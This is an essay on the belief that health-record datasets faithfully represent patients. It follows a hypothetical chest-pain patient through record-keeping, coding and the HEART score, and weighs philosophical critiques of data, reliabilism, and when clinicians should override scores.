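# The belief that datasets faithfully represent reality in data-driven medicine

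## The belief and the path from patient to dataset

Clinical AI is software that learns from health data and gives clinicians a diagnosis, a risk score, a summary or a recommendation. Much of that data comes from electronic health records, the digital files in which hospitals keep a patient's notes, test results, prescriptions and billing codes. Staff fill in those files to treat patients and bill for their care. Developers later gather the files of thousands of patients into a dataset and train a model on it. The belief at issue is that such a dataset faithfully represents the patients in it, so that a calculation on the data is as good as one on the patients themselves.

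In the philosophical paper *Lost in digitalization*, Stier (2026) flatly denies that data show the world "as it is", because someone must have a question in mind before anyone measures anything. Stier traces the belief that they do to dataism, the view that everything is quantifiable and that what is quantified is objective.

"Faithful" covers at least four claims, and a dataset can satisfy one and fail another. Accuracy means that the entries are true. Completeness means that nothing relevant to the task is missing. Coverage means that the patients in the dataset resemble the patients the model will be used on. Flawless blood tests from a clinic in a rich suburb may be a poor guide to patients at a public hospital across town. The fourth claim is that the label, the answer the model is trained to predict or graded against, means what people take it to mean. A column headed "heart attack"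 may really list the patients for whom somebody billed a heart attack. Making a dataset larger fixes none of these problems, and *Putting the data before the algorithm in big data addressing personalized healthcare* warns that sheer volume can amplify falsity.

### How routine records became training data

According to *A retrospective analysis using comorbidity detecting algorithmic software*, Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, began basing its payments to hospitals for inpatient care on diagnosis codes in 1983. The codes came from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the standard catalogue of conditions, and were used to determine a second set of codes that estimated how many resources each stay would use.

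Medicare wanted its codes in machine-readable form, which let researchers count them. According to *The Role of Electronic Health Records in Advancing Genomic Medicine*, researchers first used the codes to study why elderly people were hospitalized. They soon had problems with accuracy, and began to group codes and combine billing codes with discharge data. This grew into electronic phenotyping, which means identifying patients with a given condition by applying a rule to their records. Hospitals built data warehouses, and research networks such as eMERGE and OHDSI developed the method further. *Under-specification as the source of ambiguity and vagueness* credits these networks with much of the field's progress. Public collections of intensive care records, of which MIMIC is the best known, made data available to people without access to a hospital's records.

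Hospital records appeal to researchers because the data have already been paid for as part of patient care and cover far more people than a research team could recruit. The drawback was also known. A textbook chapter, *Genome-Wide Association Studies*, cautioned geneticists that hospitals had set up these records for care and administration, and that billing practices influenced them.

### From a pain in the chest to a number

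Health record data represent what clinicians observed and did "rather than the patient him- or herself" (*Estimating summary statistics for electronic health record laboratory data*). In *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025) divide the path to a dataset into collection, extraction and preparation, and argue that each stage can widen the gap between the patient's state and the data the model uses.

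Maria is 58 and takes tablets for high blood pressure. For three days she has felt pressure in the middle of her chest whenever she climbs stairs. It spreads into both arms, makes her sweat, and goes away when she sits down. On the third day she goes to the emergency department. If she had stayed at home, no dataset would contain this episode, so coverage can fail before anyone enters any data. *From Data-Driven to Purpose-Driven Artificial Intelligence* (Anadria, Dobbe and colleagues, 2025) describes the decision to seek care as a filter and notes that patient data over-represent wealthier people.

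At the desk Maria says she has had chest pain on and off. She now says "pain" instead of "pressure", and she leaves out the sweating because she blames it on the stairs. Nobody else can supply what she leaves out, because a symptom, unlike a rash, reaches the record only if the patient reports it.

The doctor has a few minutes. He asks the patient where it hurts, whether she smokes and whether she has had heart trouble before, but not what she was doing when the pain began. The record will have the same blank whether he didn't ask or didn't write down her answer. Such blanks are common. In *Computerized history-taking improves data quality for clinical decision-making*, Zakim, Brandberg and colleagues (2021) found no usable site of pain in the records of 213 out of 410 chest-pain patients, even though these patients had all used a computer program during the same visit to show where it hurt.

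Staff then record Maria's electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, which looks normal because she is sitting down. Her first blood test shows 20 nanograms per litre of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, and a second shows 41. In *Hospital Admission Despite Low-Risk History, Electrocardiogram, Age, Risk factors, and Troponin (HEART)*, Wang, Chou and colleagues (2026) studied six American emergency departments, five of which used an upper limit of 53 for women. Both of Maria's results are normal by that limit, but the rise of 21 between them exceeds the study's threshold of 15 for a notable change. A dataset that keeps only the last value loses that rise. Staff might also not have ordered a second test. They order tests according to how worried they are, so a missing result can itself carry information about the patient (informative missingness).

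The doctor writes "central chest pain, intermittent, three days, hypertension, ECG normal" and leaves out the stairs, the arms and the sweating. Recorded times can also be wrong. In an example from Albu and colleagues, a nurse completes a task at the bedside at 09:12 and enters it at 11:31, but the software records the time as 08:00 because that was when the task was planned.

Before Maria can leave, somebody has to choose a diagnosis code. *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes* (Tran, Tham and colleagues, 2026) describes this step in Tasmania's four public emergency departments, where the software requires a code, any clinician may enter it, even one who never met the patient, and the system does not record who entered it. Maria's code is "chest pain, unspecified", which names her complaint but not its cause. This is ordinary practice, and codes for symptoms, signs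 and abnormal findings accounted for 27% of Australian emergency presentations in 2024–25.

Next, engineers copy the hospital's tables into a warehouse. They often restrict the copy to inpatients, which excludes Maria if the doctor sends her home. If she is admitted, the copy may still omit her free-text note, because many projects take only the structured tables. Items also go missing by accident, for instance when one ward spelled a field differently for a few years, and the researcher who later uses the data is unlikely to notice.

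The researcher cleans the data by removing impossible values, making units match, and filling in blanks. Maria's blank under "pain on exertion" becomes a "no", or whatever answer is typical of patients like her. Brandberg, Sundberg and colleagues (2026), in *Computerized Self-Reported Medical History Taking to Support Early Rule Out*, converted every variable in four chest-pain scores to yes or no. A computer needs some conversion like this, but "usually on the stairs" then has to be recorded as one or the other. Cleaning can also go too far, and Albu and colleagues advise against correcting errors by hand because a model trained on corrected data will have to work with uncorrected data on the ward.

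Each case still needs a label. Suppose the model predicts acute coronary syndrome, meaning a heart attack or the unstable angina that can precede one, within 30 days. The label should rest on a reference standard, the test or judgement that the field accepts as correct. Brandberg and colleagues had a board-certified cardiologist verify each diagnosis, which takes time and money. A cheaper option is a proxy, a recorded quantity used in place of the one that is wanted. They openly used hospital admission as a proxy for the physicians' own risk estimates, which they lacked. They counted every admitted patient as "nonlow risk", although hospitals admit people for many other reasons. Incomplete follow-up can also make a label wrong. If Maria goes home and has her heart attack in another region, her label may be "no event".

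Sometimes the only labels available are clinicians' judgements. Anadria and colleagues argue that a model trained on these cannot outperform the clinicians who made those judgements. That may be slightly too strong, since a model could average out individual mistakes, but nobody could show the improvement with those labels.

The last step is to calculate the HEART score, which adds up 0 to 2 points each for history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin. A total below 4 counts as low risk. The score is a simple sum that does not learn from data, so it is not clinical AI in the sense used here, but readers can inspect its arithmetic. To score the history, Brandberg and colleagues asked whether the pain was central, whether exertion or emotion brought it on, and whether rest or nitrates relieved it. Three yeses made the history highly suspicious, two made it moderately suspicious, and one or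 none made it slightly suspicious.

| Component | Maria as she is | Maria in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| History | 2 | 0 |
| ECG | 0 | 0 |
| Age | 1 | 1 |
| Risk factors | 1 | 1 |
| Troponin | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 2 |

Every entry in the right-hand column follows correctly from the data, but Maria still moves into the low-risk group because two blanks were treated as "no". The physicians who devised the score left the history to the doctor's judgement, which might or might not have caught this. The same thing can happen in a learned model with hundreds of inputs, where no one could find it by hand.

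Records can still be useful for prediction. Albu and colleagues point out that the data are good enough to support patient care, which suggests that they could be good enough for models. That inference is weaker than it seems, because clinicians can also observe the patient directly, and Albu and colleagues acknowledge that staff may know slightly more than the system holds. But a model does not need complete information to do well on average. If the same gaps occur in training and in use, its predictions may be accurate overall for a thousand patients but wrong for an individual such as Maria.

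### Three ways of holding the belief

Some people have stated the belief as a doctrine. The review *From hype to reality* reports claims that hypothesis-driven science was over and that all new insights would come from algorithms run on large datasets, and it calls such claims overly optimistic. Others express milder versions in passing. *Sepsis in silico*, a review of how to identify sepsis in records, says that electronic health records provide "a comprehensive view of a patient's overall health". In psychiatry, Oudin, Maatoug and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Phenotyping*, see data from phones and wearables as a potential source of objectivity, but warn that quantification may dispossess patients of their own distress.

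Developers can hold the belief as a working assumption without ever asserting it. Anadria and colleagues contrast two traditions of modelling. In the first, which developed when data were scarce, modellers put their effort into deciding what to measure and how. In the second, which developed with plentiful data, they largely take the data at face value and judge a model by its predictions on cases held back from training. A developer in the second tradition would probably agree that records are incomplete. But the held-back cases come from the same records as the training cases. Maria's stairs are missing from both, so the test cannot show that they matter.

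An institution can also build the belief into a rule. When an insurer pays by diagnosis code, the code counts as the diagnosis for payment, whatever the staff think of it. In the hospitals that Wang and colleagues studied, the record software had a built-in form for the clinical part of the HEART score, and the hospitals used the score as a quality metric, but physicians could still admit anyone they chose. If a hospital required physicians to discharge every patient who scored below 4, it would be treating Maria's score of 2 as a fact about her.

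The difference between the doctrine and the rule matters for evidence because a survey of clinicians' opinions could detect the doctrine and miss the rule entirely. Distinguishing them also separates three easily confused questions: whether the belief is false, who holds it, and whether it causes anyone to follow bad advice.

### Following a score and going against it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing the evidence against it. An intensive care physician interviewed for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* worried about colleagues "treating what AI says as golden" without knowing how developers had trained it, but did not describe a case of this happening.

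Automation bias can lead to overreliance, in which a clinician follows a wrong output when other available evidence could have shown that it was wrong. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* cites an example from mammography. Radiologists who worked with computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas on a scan, were more likely to miss abnormalities that the software had also missed, even though they had the images in front of them. Overreliance can also occur without automation bias, such as when a doctor follows a wrong score because the waiting room is full or because hospital policy requires it.

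An override is a clinician's decision to act against the output. Wang and colleagues studied 33,392 patients with low-risk HEART scores, 2,101 of whom physicians admitted anyway. Within 30 days, 1.90% of those admitted had died, had a heart attack or undergone a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 0.26% of those sent home. The difference is probably partly due to doctors seeing something the score missed. But procedures account for 29 of the 40 events among admitted patients, and admission leads to the tests that lead to procedures. Heart attacks were about equally rare in both groups.

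Most of the factors that influenced those physicians were measurable, such as changing troponin levels, heart failure or kidney disease. They were in the record, but the score omitted or simplified them.

This affects how anyone could check Maria's score of 2. Suppose her doctor has doubts and rereads his note. He finds central, intermittent pain and a normal ECG, which fit a low score because the score was calculated from those entries. From this agreement he can conclude only that the sum is right. A second model trained on the same records would have the same gaps, and an explanation that listed the inputs would show "no pain on exertion" as a reason for reassurance. To test the score, he needs information that did not go into it. He could use the two troponin values, if he looks at the numbers and not just the word "normal". He could also ask Maria what brings the pain on and what stops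 it, and her answers would raise the score to 4.

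## Philosophical arguments about whether data can picture a patient

Several philosophers and media scholars think a dataset can show patients only as the decision about what to record allows, and somebody has to make that decision before any record exists. Maria's doctor could correct her score because she was still in the room and he could ask about the stairs. A developer could add that question to the dataset and require every doctor to ask it, but on this view even a dataset with no blanks would have the same limit.

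### How people came to trust the record

The ideal of a record free of human judgement is older than computers. Gitelman and Jackson (2013), in the introduction to *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron*, follow the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison, who found that "mechanical objectivity" became a dominant ideal in the sciences only in the middle of the nineteenth century. Scientists who held this ideal tried to keep themselves out of the result by letting an instrument record it. Photography seemed to fulfil the ideal, and one of its inventors, Henry Fox Talbot, called his account of it *The Pencil of Nature*, as if light drew the picture unaided. But the photographer still chose where to stand and when to shoot. Scientists also had rival ideals, one of which was the trained judgement that a diagnostician uses to read a blurry scan.

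In *Algorithmic emergence?*, Emah and Bennett (2025) argue that evidence-based medicine, the movement to base treatment on the best available research, taught clinicians in the British health service to rely on measurable data over subjective knowledge, whether their own or the patient's. They also argue that it suited administrators who had to show value for money. If they are right, developers of clinical AI did not have to persuade hospitals to rank numbers above testimony. Some people within medicine opposed this ranking and pressed for care built around the individual patient.

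Large datasets then gave the ideal a new form. *Critical Questions for Big Data* (boyd and Crawford, 2012) defines big data as a mixture of technology, analysis and mythology, where the mythology is the widespread belief that large datasets offer a higher form of knowledge, "with the aura of truth, objectivity, and accuracy". Its main example is a 2008 essay by Chris Anderson, editor-in-chief of *Wired*, who wrote that with enough data "the numbers speak for themselves" and that researchers could drop their theories of human behaviour.

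In *Datafication, dataism and dataveillance*, van Dijck (2014) called this conviction dataism and described it as a widespread secular belief. In her account, people believe that numbers capture human behaviour objectively, and they also trust the institutions that collect and interpret the numbers. Stier's definition, quoted earlier, keeps only the belief about numbers, but trust in institutions matters in a hospital. A doctor may accept a score because the hospital bought the software, without having any opinion about data. Most of van Dijck's cases come from social media, but she also draws a comparison with MRI scans, where signs of disease do not simply appear, because technicians spent decades learning how to position bodies and adjust the machines.

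A Project DISCO blog post, *Why Nobody Said Big Data Is Truth*, accused Crawford of attacking a straw man when she said in a talk that the objectivity of data is a myth. Anderson's essay shows that at least one prominent person came close to saying that data are objective, but not that the belief is widespread. Neither boyd and Crawford nor van Dijck counted believers; they quote enthusiasts, which is enough to show that the doctrine existed. A philosopher can test whether it is true without knowing how many people hold it.

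### What the attack on "raw" data proves

The slogan that raw data is an oxymoron comes from the historian of science Geoffrey Bowker. Gitelman and Jackson's reasoning for it is that the world does not come divided into data. Someone has to mark off a piece of it and treat that piece as a datum. That takes some prior idea of what matters, so interpretation begins before anyone collects anything. Maria's three days of discomfort did not contain "episodes", a "site" or a value for "on exertion". Cardiologists use those divisions because they have a theory about narrowed arteries.

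boyd and Crawford carry the argument into later stages. Cleaning a dataset means deciding which variables to count and which to ignore, and they regard that decision as inherently subjective. They also attack the idea that size makes up for poor selection. Many researchers who used Twitter data were careful about its limits, but news coverage of their work tended to dwell on how many millions of "people" they had studied. An account is not a person, and 40% of Twitter's active users at the time signed in only to read. A huge dataset also offers more chances to find patterns that mean nothing. One data miner showed as much by finding a strong correlation between the American stock market and butter production in Bangladesh.

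These points refute Anderson, but they undermine medical data less than the slogan suggests. Somebody chose to measure temperature and where to put the thermometer, but choosing a question does not determine the answer, and a patient at 40 degrees still has a fever. Gitelman and Jackson would agree, since they deny that objectivity is bad or mythical and doubt that anyone could dispute that data are never entirely raw. boyd and Crawford likewise deny that all interpretations are equally good. So these points do not refute the claim of accuracy, which is that the entries are true. The argument about Twitter does refute one common defence of coverage, that a dataset must resemble the wider population because it is enormous. It does not settle whether the patients in a particular dataset resemble those in a particular clinic, which somebody has to check.

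### Data as evidence for a claim

The philosopher Sabina Leonelli denies that data are representations. In *What Counts as Scientific Data?* (2015), she proposes that an object counts as a datum if somebody treats it as potential evidence for a claim about the world and people can pass it to one another. She calls this account relational because whether something is a datum depends on how people use it, not on what it is made of. Even a colony of genetically engineered mice can be data for a claim about how mice with that genome behave.

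Leonelli argues against the view that a datum stands for one particular feature of reality, whoever uses it. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, came close to this view when it defined data as numbers, characters or images that "designate an attribute of a phenomenon". Leonelli objects that scientists often produce data before they know what the data might be about, for instance because they have access to a new instrument. She also points out that the same data can serve as evidence about many different things, which she considers central to their value.

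Maria's second troponin result illustrates the latter objection. A cardiologist could use it as evidence about her heart muscle, and a kidney specialist as evidence about her kidneys, since kidney disease can also raise troponin. A researcher could use the fact that staff ordered a second test as evidence that they were worried. What the result represents depends on what the person using it wants to find out.

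This account counts most against the label claim. A diagnosis code has no built-in meaning that a developer can read off. "Chest pain, unspecified" is good evidence that Maria came in complaining of chest pain, but poor evidence about the cause. A developer who uses codes as labels for heart disease is making a claim based on that evidence, and needs to argue that the evidence is strong enough.

Accuracy is a harder problem for Leonelli's relational account, which holds that data have no truth value in themselves. That view fits a photograph of an embryo better than a line in a medical record. The entry "troponin 41" in a patient's record is a statement about that patient's blood, and it is false if the laboratory mixed up two tubes. A defender of the relational account can reply that the reading is the datum and the statement about the patient's blood is the claim it supports. But that claim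 can still be inaccurate, and the hospital still has to find out whose blood was in the tube.

In *What Distinguishes Data from Models?*, Leonelli (2018) explains why the representational view tempts people who build models. If the content of data is fixed, only the analysis can go wrong, and statistics can check the analysis. The philosopher Patrick Suppes drew this conclusion in 1962, writing that once researchers have put their data into standard form, every remaining question of systematic evaluation is a formal one. Leonelli disagrees because choices made while preparing the data continue to limit what the data can show. In a British project on plant roots, she identified seven stages between preparing the specimens and the final analysis, and what the researchers counted as data could change at each stage. The usual test of clinical AI, on cases held back from the same dataset, follows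 Suppes's view because it starts after the data have been prepared and takes them as given.

On Leonelli's account, data can picture patients, but only because somebody has arranged them to do so for a stated purpose and can be asked to defend the arrangement. She uses "data model" for an arrangement of data that researchers make in order to represent something. A table of chest-pain patients, cleaned and labelled to stand for people at risk of a heart attack, would fit that description. She leaves scientists to judge which arrangements are good, so her argument cannot show that any particular medical dataset is unfaithful.

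### Three places where information goes missing

Stier applies the critique to the individual patient. Like Gitelman and Jackson, he starts from the premise that people collect data to answer a question they already have. He adds that data are not knowledge, because people must first interpret data to get information and then use that information to gain knowledge. Physicians also need wisdom, which for Stier includes balancing a patient's short-term and long-term interests. In Maria's case, the "41" is a datum, the fact that her troponin has doubled is information, and the conclusion that her heart muscle may be short of blood would be knowledge. None of these determines whether she should stay in hospital if she badly wants to go home.

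This is a good reason not to treat a dataset as all that medicine needs, but it doesn't refute any of the four claims about faithfulness. Even a perfectly faithful picture of Maria would not be enough for the doctor to decide what to do.

Stier's argument about lost information bears more directly on the belief. He distinguishes three points at which information can be lost. In datafication, somebody turns part of the patient's life into something recordable, so "pressure when I climb the stairs" becomes "chest pain". Primary digitization turns a continuous quantity into separate digital values, such as the series of numbers a machine produces from the voltage of Maria's heart. Secondary digitization turns those values into points on a scale. Her troponin results of 20 and 41 both become 0, and her age of 58 scores one point, as would an age of 64. Stier takes the two kinds of digitization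 from a review by Suzuki and colleagues. He adds datafication himself because the review did not explicitly discuss losses that occur before there is a measurement to digitize. He thinks the losses accumulate, since each step can only work with what the previous one left.

Information theory has an exact version of this last point, called the data processing inequality. Let D be the patient's true diagnosis, M the measurements, and S a score that a computer calculates from M alone. Write I(D; M) for the mutual information between D and M, which is the amount by which knowing M reduces uncertainty about D. Then

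I(D; S) ≤ I(D; M).

No calculation on the measurements can add information about the diagnosis that the measurements lacked. A more sophisticated model trained on Maria's record could make better use of the entries, but it could not recover the detail about the stairs unless another entry indicated it.

The same inequality also shows the argument's limits. Its two sides are equal whenever the score keeps everything in the measurements that bears on the diagnosis, however much else it discards. Rounding a temperature of 38.64 to 38.6 loses information about the temperature but almost certainly none about whether the patient has pneumonia. When digitizing a continuous signal, engineers can even rebuild the original exactly from separate samples if they take more than two per cycle of its highest frequency, although rounding each sample still introduces a small error.

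Stier has good grounds for saying that something is always missing from a record, so no record contains the whole patient. But a record is complete if it contains what is relevant to the task, so to show that records are incomplete, he would also have to show that the missing information matters. It does in Maria's case, because exertional pain is part of the history score. Whether it matters in general is an empirical question, which Stier does not claim to answer. He writes that his claims do not rest on empirical evidence and that his point is "rather a warning than a prediction". He says only that he tends to assume that information is lost.

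### Personality neglect and homogenization

Stier proposes two new terms for ways software can fail an individual without discriminating against any group. One of them, personality neglect bias, is the systematic disregard of a person's psychological makeup, habits or preferences. Suppose Maria looks after a disabled brother and would accept a slightly higher risk to sleep at home. If the software has no field for this, it will give her the same recommendation it gives someone who prefers the safety of a ward.

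Homogenization bias arises when developers tune a system to average outcomes or majority patterns, so that it works for typical patients but fails unusual ones. It usually occurs with personality neglect, but neglect can also occur alone. For example, software might distinguish patients finely by their blood tests and still be unable to account for what they want.

An invented example shows how homogenization could affect Maria. In a group of 1,000 women, every record matches hers, with the same age, the same normal ECG and a "no" under exertional pain. Ten of the women will have a heart attack within a month. A model that fits the data well gives each woman a risk of 1%, because it must give the same answer for patients with the same recorded values. But 100 of the women do have pain on exertion that nobody recorded, and eight of the ten heart attacks happen to them. Their risk is 8%, while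 the other 900 women have a risk of about 0.2%. The 1% estimate is correct as an average for the whole group, but it is too low for the women with pain and too high for the rest.

The problem here is the missing answer about exertional pain, not averaging. If the hospital recorded that pain properly, the same method would separate the hundred women from the rest. Averaging itself becomes a problem when there are too few unusual patients for a model to learn their pattern, even from good records. Researchers can therefore test for homogenization by comparing a model's errors in typical and unusual patients.

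Personality neglect is harder to classify. Stier defines a bias, in short, as a systematic error. A tool that only estimates Maria's risk of a heart attack makes no error by ignoring her brother, since he has no effect on her arteries, but a tool that recommends admission does. The same dataset can therefore be complete enough for the estimate but not for the recommendation. A developer who moves from the first to the second without collecting more data makes the dataset less faithful to its purpose.

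### Whether reliable predictions are enough

Many defenders of clinical AI would grant nearly all the arguments that data cannot faithfully picture a patient, but deny that this matters. They can argue that a model needs to predict well, not mirror the world. Philosophers call the general position reliabilism, the view that a belief can be justified because the process that produced it usually gets things right, even if nobody can explain how. Alex John London has made the best-known medical case for something like it. *Epistemic authority and medical AI* (Kerasidou and Kerasidou, 2025) reports that he compares medical AI to lithium, which doctors prescribe as a mood stabilizer although they do not know why it works. London adds that doctors' own recommendations can be just as opaque and dependent on association. He concludes that being able to explain a result should matter less than being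 able to produce it.

Stier answers that a drug's mechanism stays the same while some software changes. Developers can lock a model after training or let it keep learning from new data after a regulator approves it. He expects future decision support to keep learning. Even a locked model might draw on different databases from one day to the next, which would make past success a weaker guide to future success.

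The contrast is less sharp than he makes it. An antibiotic molecule does not change either, yet the drug stops working when bacteria become resistant. Doctors respond by monitoring resistance rather than giving up antibiotics, and a hospital could monitor a model in the same way. The objection is strong against software that nobody rechecks, but it does not show that opaque software cannot be reliable.

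His other answer is better. Experience can support the claim that the system has proved successful for this population, but not that it has proved successful for this patient, who has never followed its advice before. Stier admits that the same gap exists for every treatment and argues that it matters little when doctors understand the mechanism. Maria's case suggests why he may be right. A doctor who knows that narrowed arteries cannot deliver enough blood during effort also knows that a missing answer about stairs could be crucial, while a doctor who knows only that the model is usually right cannot tell which missing facts to worry about.

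The reliability reply also depends on more of the original belief than its defenders tend to notice. They can give up completeness, because a model may predict well from partial information. But measuring reliability means comparing predictions with labels. If Maria has her heart attack in another region and her label reads "no event", a prediction of "no event" will count as correct. The test also uses particular patients, and its result carries over to others only if they are similar in the ways that matter. So a reliabilist needs the label and coverage claims to hold at least roughly, and the data to be accurate enough that errors do not distort the test. Good predictions cannot replace these claims, because nobody can know that the predictions are good without them.

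### Correlation and cause

Kerasidou and Kerasidou object to London on different grounds. They ask whether medical AI could be an epistemic authority, meaning a person or system whose superior position in a field entitles it to tell others what to believe. If so, doctors might even have a duty to defer to it. The question is somewhat urgent in practice because, as they note, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has approved a skin cancer detection system that can also work autonomously.

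Kerasidou and Kerasidou build their argument on the work of Dylan Mirek Popowicz, who holds that a doctor's authority comes from knowing how to conduct a certain kind of inquiry, not from having more true beliefs than her patient. Scientific medicine forms and tests hypotheses to find out why something happens, whereas machine learning searches existing data for correlations that may hold only in the setting the data came from. They conclude that as long as medicine seeks causes as well as accurate correlations, AI can be a useful tool for doctors but not an authority over them. Emah and Bennett similarly worry that medical AI could be what Stark calls a "conjectural science", in which people take an association in the data as a sign of some underlying process and see no need to confirm it.

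Kerasidou and Kerasidou accept that doctors often act without knowing the cause, as with lithium, but they point out that medicine treats this as a gap and tries to close it, partly through randomized trials. Accepting something merely because it works may be sensible in practice, but in their view it is not a reason to think one knows.

This reply conflates two meanings of "why". If it means the mechanism, much of the best evidence in medicine fails to supply it. A randomized trial of lithium, for example, can show that the drug causes an improvement without showing how. If "why" means that one thing causes another, trials do establish that, but a hospital could also run a trial of an AI system by randomly assigning some doctors to use it. A good result would show that using the system causes better outcomes, without revealing anything new about the disease.

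The distinction between correlation and cause still matters, and how much depends on the task. A stable correlation is enough to estimate whether Maria is having a heart attack, but to decide whether admission would help her, the doctor needs to know what effect it would have. In the American study of the HEART score, low-risk patients whom doctors admitted had cardiac events several times as often as those they sent home. A model trained on those records could correctly learn that admission is associated with more events, but treating that association as a reason not to admit patients would mean sending home those who worried their doctors most.

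Researchers can sometimes estimate a treatment's effect from medical records without a trial, but only if the records include whatever influenced both the doctors' choice of treatment and the outcome. Prediction requires far less complete records. A dataset that is good enough to forecast heart attacks may therefore be useless for deciding whom to admit, even if every entry is true.

### Selective doctors and richer data

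One objection to the criticism that data are selective is that doctors are selective too. It would be unfair to compare a partial dataset with a doctor who notices everything. Maria's doctor, for example, asked where it hurt but forgot to ask what brought it on. Philosophers have long argued that observation depends on what the observer already believes, and Leonelli traces the modern form of this idea to the physicist Pierre Duhem. Stier himself grants that a physician who lays a hand on a patient's forehead is collecting data, and that nobody can experience another person's illness.

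The reply that clinicians are selective too succeeds against anyone who thinks a clinician simply sees the patient as she is. But the two kinds of selection still differ, because a doctor can notice a mistake and ask another question, which is no longer possible when the dataset is finished and the patient went home months ago. The doctor has this advantage because the inquiry is still going on, and software can take part in an ongoing inquiry too. Swedish patients with chest pain told a computer program where it hurt, and their answers were often missing from their doctors' notes. A critic who relies on the doctor's ability to ask questions therefore has to accept that a program can sometimes ask more thoroughly.

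Developers might be able to close the gap by collecting more kinds of data. Stier describes plans to collect "real-world data", which people produce outside the clinic. It includes step counts and locations, emotions inferred from video or social media posts, the number and length of phone calls, and air quality. Some of this could have helped Maria. For example, a watch could have recorded her slowing down on the stairs three days in a row, which was the detail lost from her record.

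Using more data sources also creates more chances to misread them. boyd and Crawford warn that combining several error-prone datasets can magnify the errors. They add that even a correct measurement can mislead. Phone data may show that a man spends more time with his colleagues than with his wife, but this doesn't mean he cares about them more. Data from Maria's watch could be misread in a similar way, since people slow down on stairs for many reasons, including a sore knee.

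Stier's more basic doubt is that monitoring mostly adds detail about the physical body, which instruments can measure, and little about the lived body, the body as the patient experiences it. A questionnaire would capture some of that experience, but only in answer to questions somebody thought to include. Data chosen in advance may be enough for a narrow task. Cardiologists have a fairly good idea of what bears on a heart attack, so a hospital could in principle record most of it and test whether anything important is missing. But nobody can list beforehand all the data needed to decide what to do about Maria, because what is relevant depends partly on what she turns out to care about.

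## Arguments about why the belief makes overriding harder

The main argument that the belief makes overriding harder is that a justified override often rests on evidence the model lacks, and someone who takes the dataset to be complete for the task thinks there is no such evidence. If Maria's doctor wants to admit her despite a score of 2, his best reason to think the score is wrong for her is what she would tell him about the stairs, which nobody recorded. Someone who thinks the dataset is complete will conclude that the doctor is mistaken, either because he misjudged something the model already counted or because something irrelevant swayed him.

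If the doctor himself holds the belief, he drops his doubt. If only his head of department holds it, he keeps the doubt but has no argument she will accept, because his reason, that the patient gets her symptoms on the stairs, is not in the file.

The argument does not cover every override. A doctor may also override because the software mishandles something in the record, such as the rise in troponin that the HEART score leaves out, or because the patient wants something the software does not take into account. A person who thinks the data are complete could consistently accept an override of the first kind. In the American study of the HEART score, most of the factors that led doctors to admit low-risk patients were in the record, so the argument may apply to only a minority of overrides there. The conclusion also requires a belief that the model uses the data well, which someone who thinks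 the data are complete may not hold. Finally, the argument describes only what would follow if people believed the data were complete, and does not show that they do.

### An override in numbers

Suppose a model puts Maria's risk of a heart attack at 5%, and that this is correct for patients with her record. Her doctor then notices that she turned grey and clammy on the short walk from the waiting room, which nobody has entered. To combine this sign with the 5%, he needs its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the sign is in patients who have the condition than in patients who don't. The rule is

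odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

A risk of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. If the likelihood ratio is 10 (an invented figure), the odds become 10 to 19, which is a risk of 10/29, or about 34%.

He may use a ratio taken from patients in general only if the sign is independent of the model's inputs. This means that among patients with a heart attack, and likewise among those without one, knowing the recorded values would not help anyone guess who is clammy. Otherwise he needs the ratio among patients whose records match hers:

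likelihood ratio = P(sign | heart attack, record) / P(sign | no heart attack, record).

In the invented group of 1,000 women with identical records, for example, ten had a heart attack. Eight of those ten (80%) had pain on exertion, compared with 92 of the other 990 (9.3%), so the pain was about 8.6 times as common among women who had a heart attack. Knowing that a woman has this pain therefore raises her estimated risk from 1% to 8%.

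Now suppose the doctor assumes the model has already taken the clamminess into account, since it has Maria's pulse and blood pressure, and leaves the risk at 5%. If the sign was independent, he has underestimated her risk almost sevenfold, and nothing will alert him to the error because his estimate matches the one on the screen.

But his assumption could also be nearly right. If clammy patients usually have a fast pulse, the 5% already reflects most of the information in the sign, and its ratio among patients with Maria's record may be only 1.5. The odds become 1.5 to 19, a risk of about 7%. If the hospital admits patients whose risk is above 10%, a doctor who uses a ratio of 10 will confidently but mistakenly admit her.

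| Ratio the doctor uses | True ratio | His estimate | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 34% | 34% |
| 1 (he thinks the model has counted the sign) | 10 | 5% | 34% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 34% | 7% |

With a threshold of 10%, the sign justifies admission only if its true likelihood ratio is above about 2.1. The doctor will rarely know whether it is, because nobody can calculate the ratio from a dataset that doesn't contain the sign. He has to rely on general studies and his own memory, and he may remember the clammy patients who turned out to be ill more readily than the ones who went home.

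### Broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a good override in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. A broken leg is too rare for the formula to include, but it is easy to see and almost certainly means he won't go.

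Few clinical signs are like that, and Meehl was not encouraging clinicians to look for exceptions. He compared their predictions with those of simple statistical rules and found that the rules generally did as well or better. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 such studies. Depending on the analysis, the statistical method was substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of them, and clinicians were substantially more accurate in 6% to 16%. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) had argued that clinicians who are free to depart from a statistical rule find too many exceptions, and so introduce more errors than they correct.

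This research is the best argument for deferring to a score, and it doesn't depend on the belief that the data are complete. A doctor can know that the record has gaps and also know that he is bad at judging what they mean. In the last row of the table, he would have done better to ignore the sign, because 5% is much closer to 7% than 34% is. So a doctor who follows a score against his own impression doesn't necessarily think the dataset is a complete picture of the patient.

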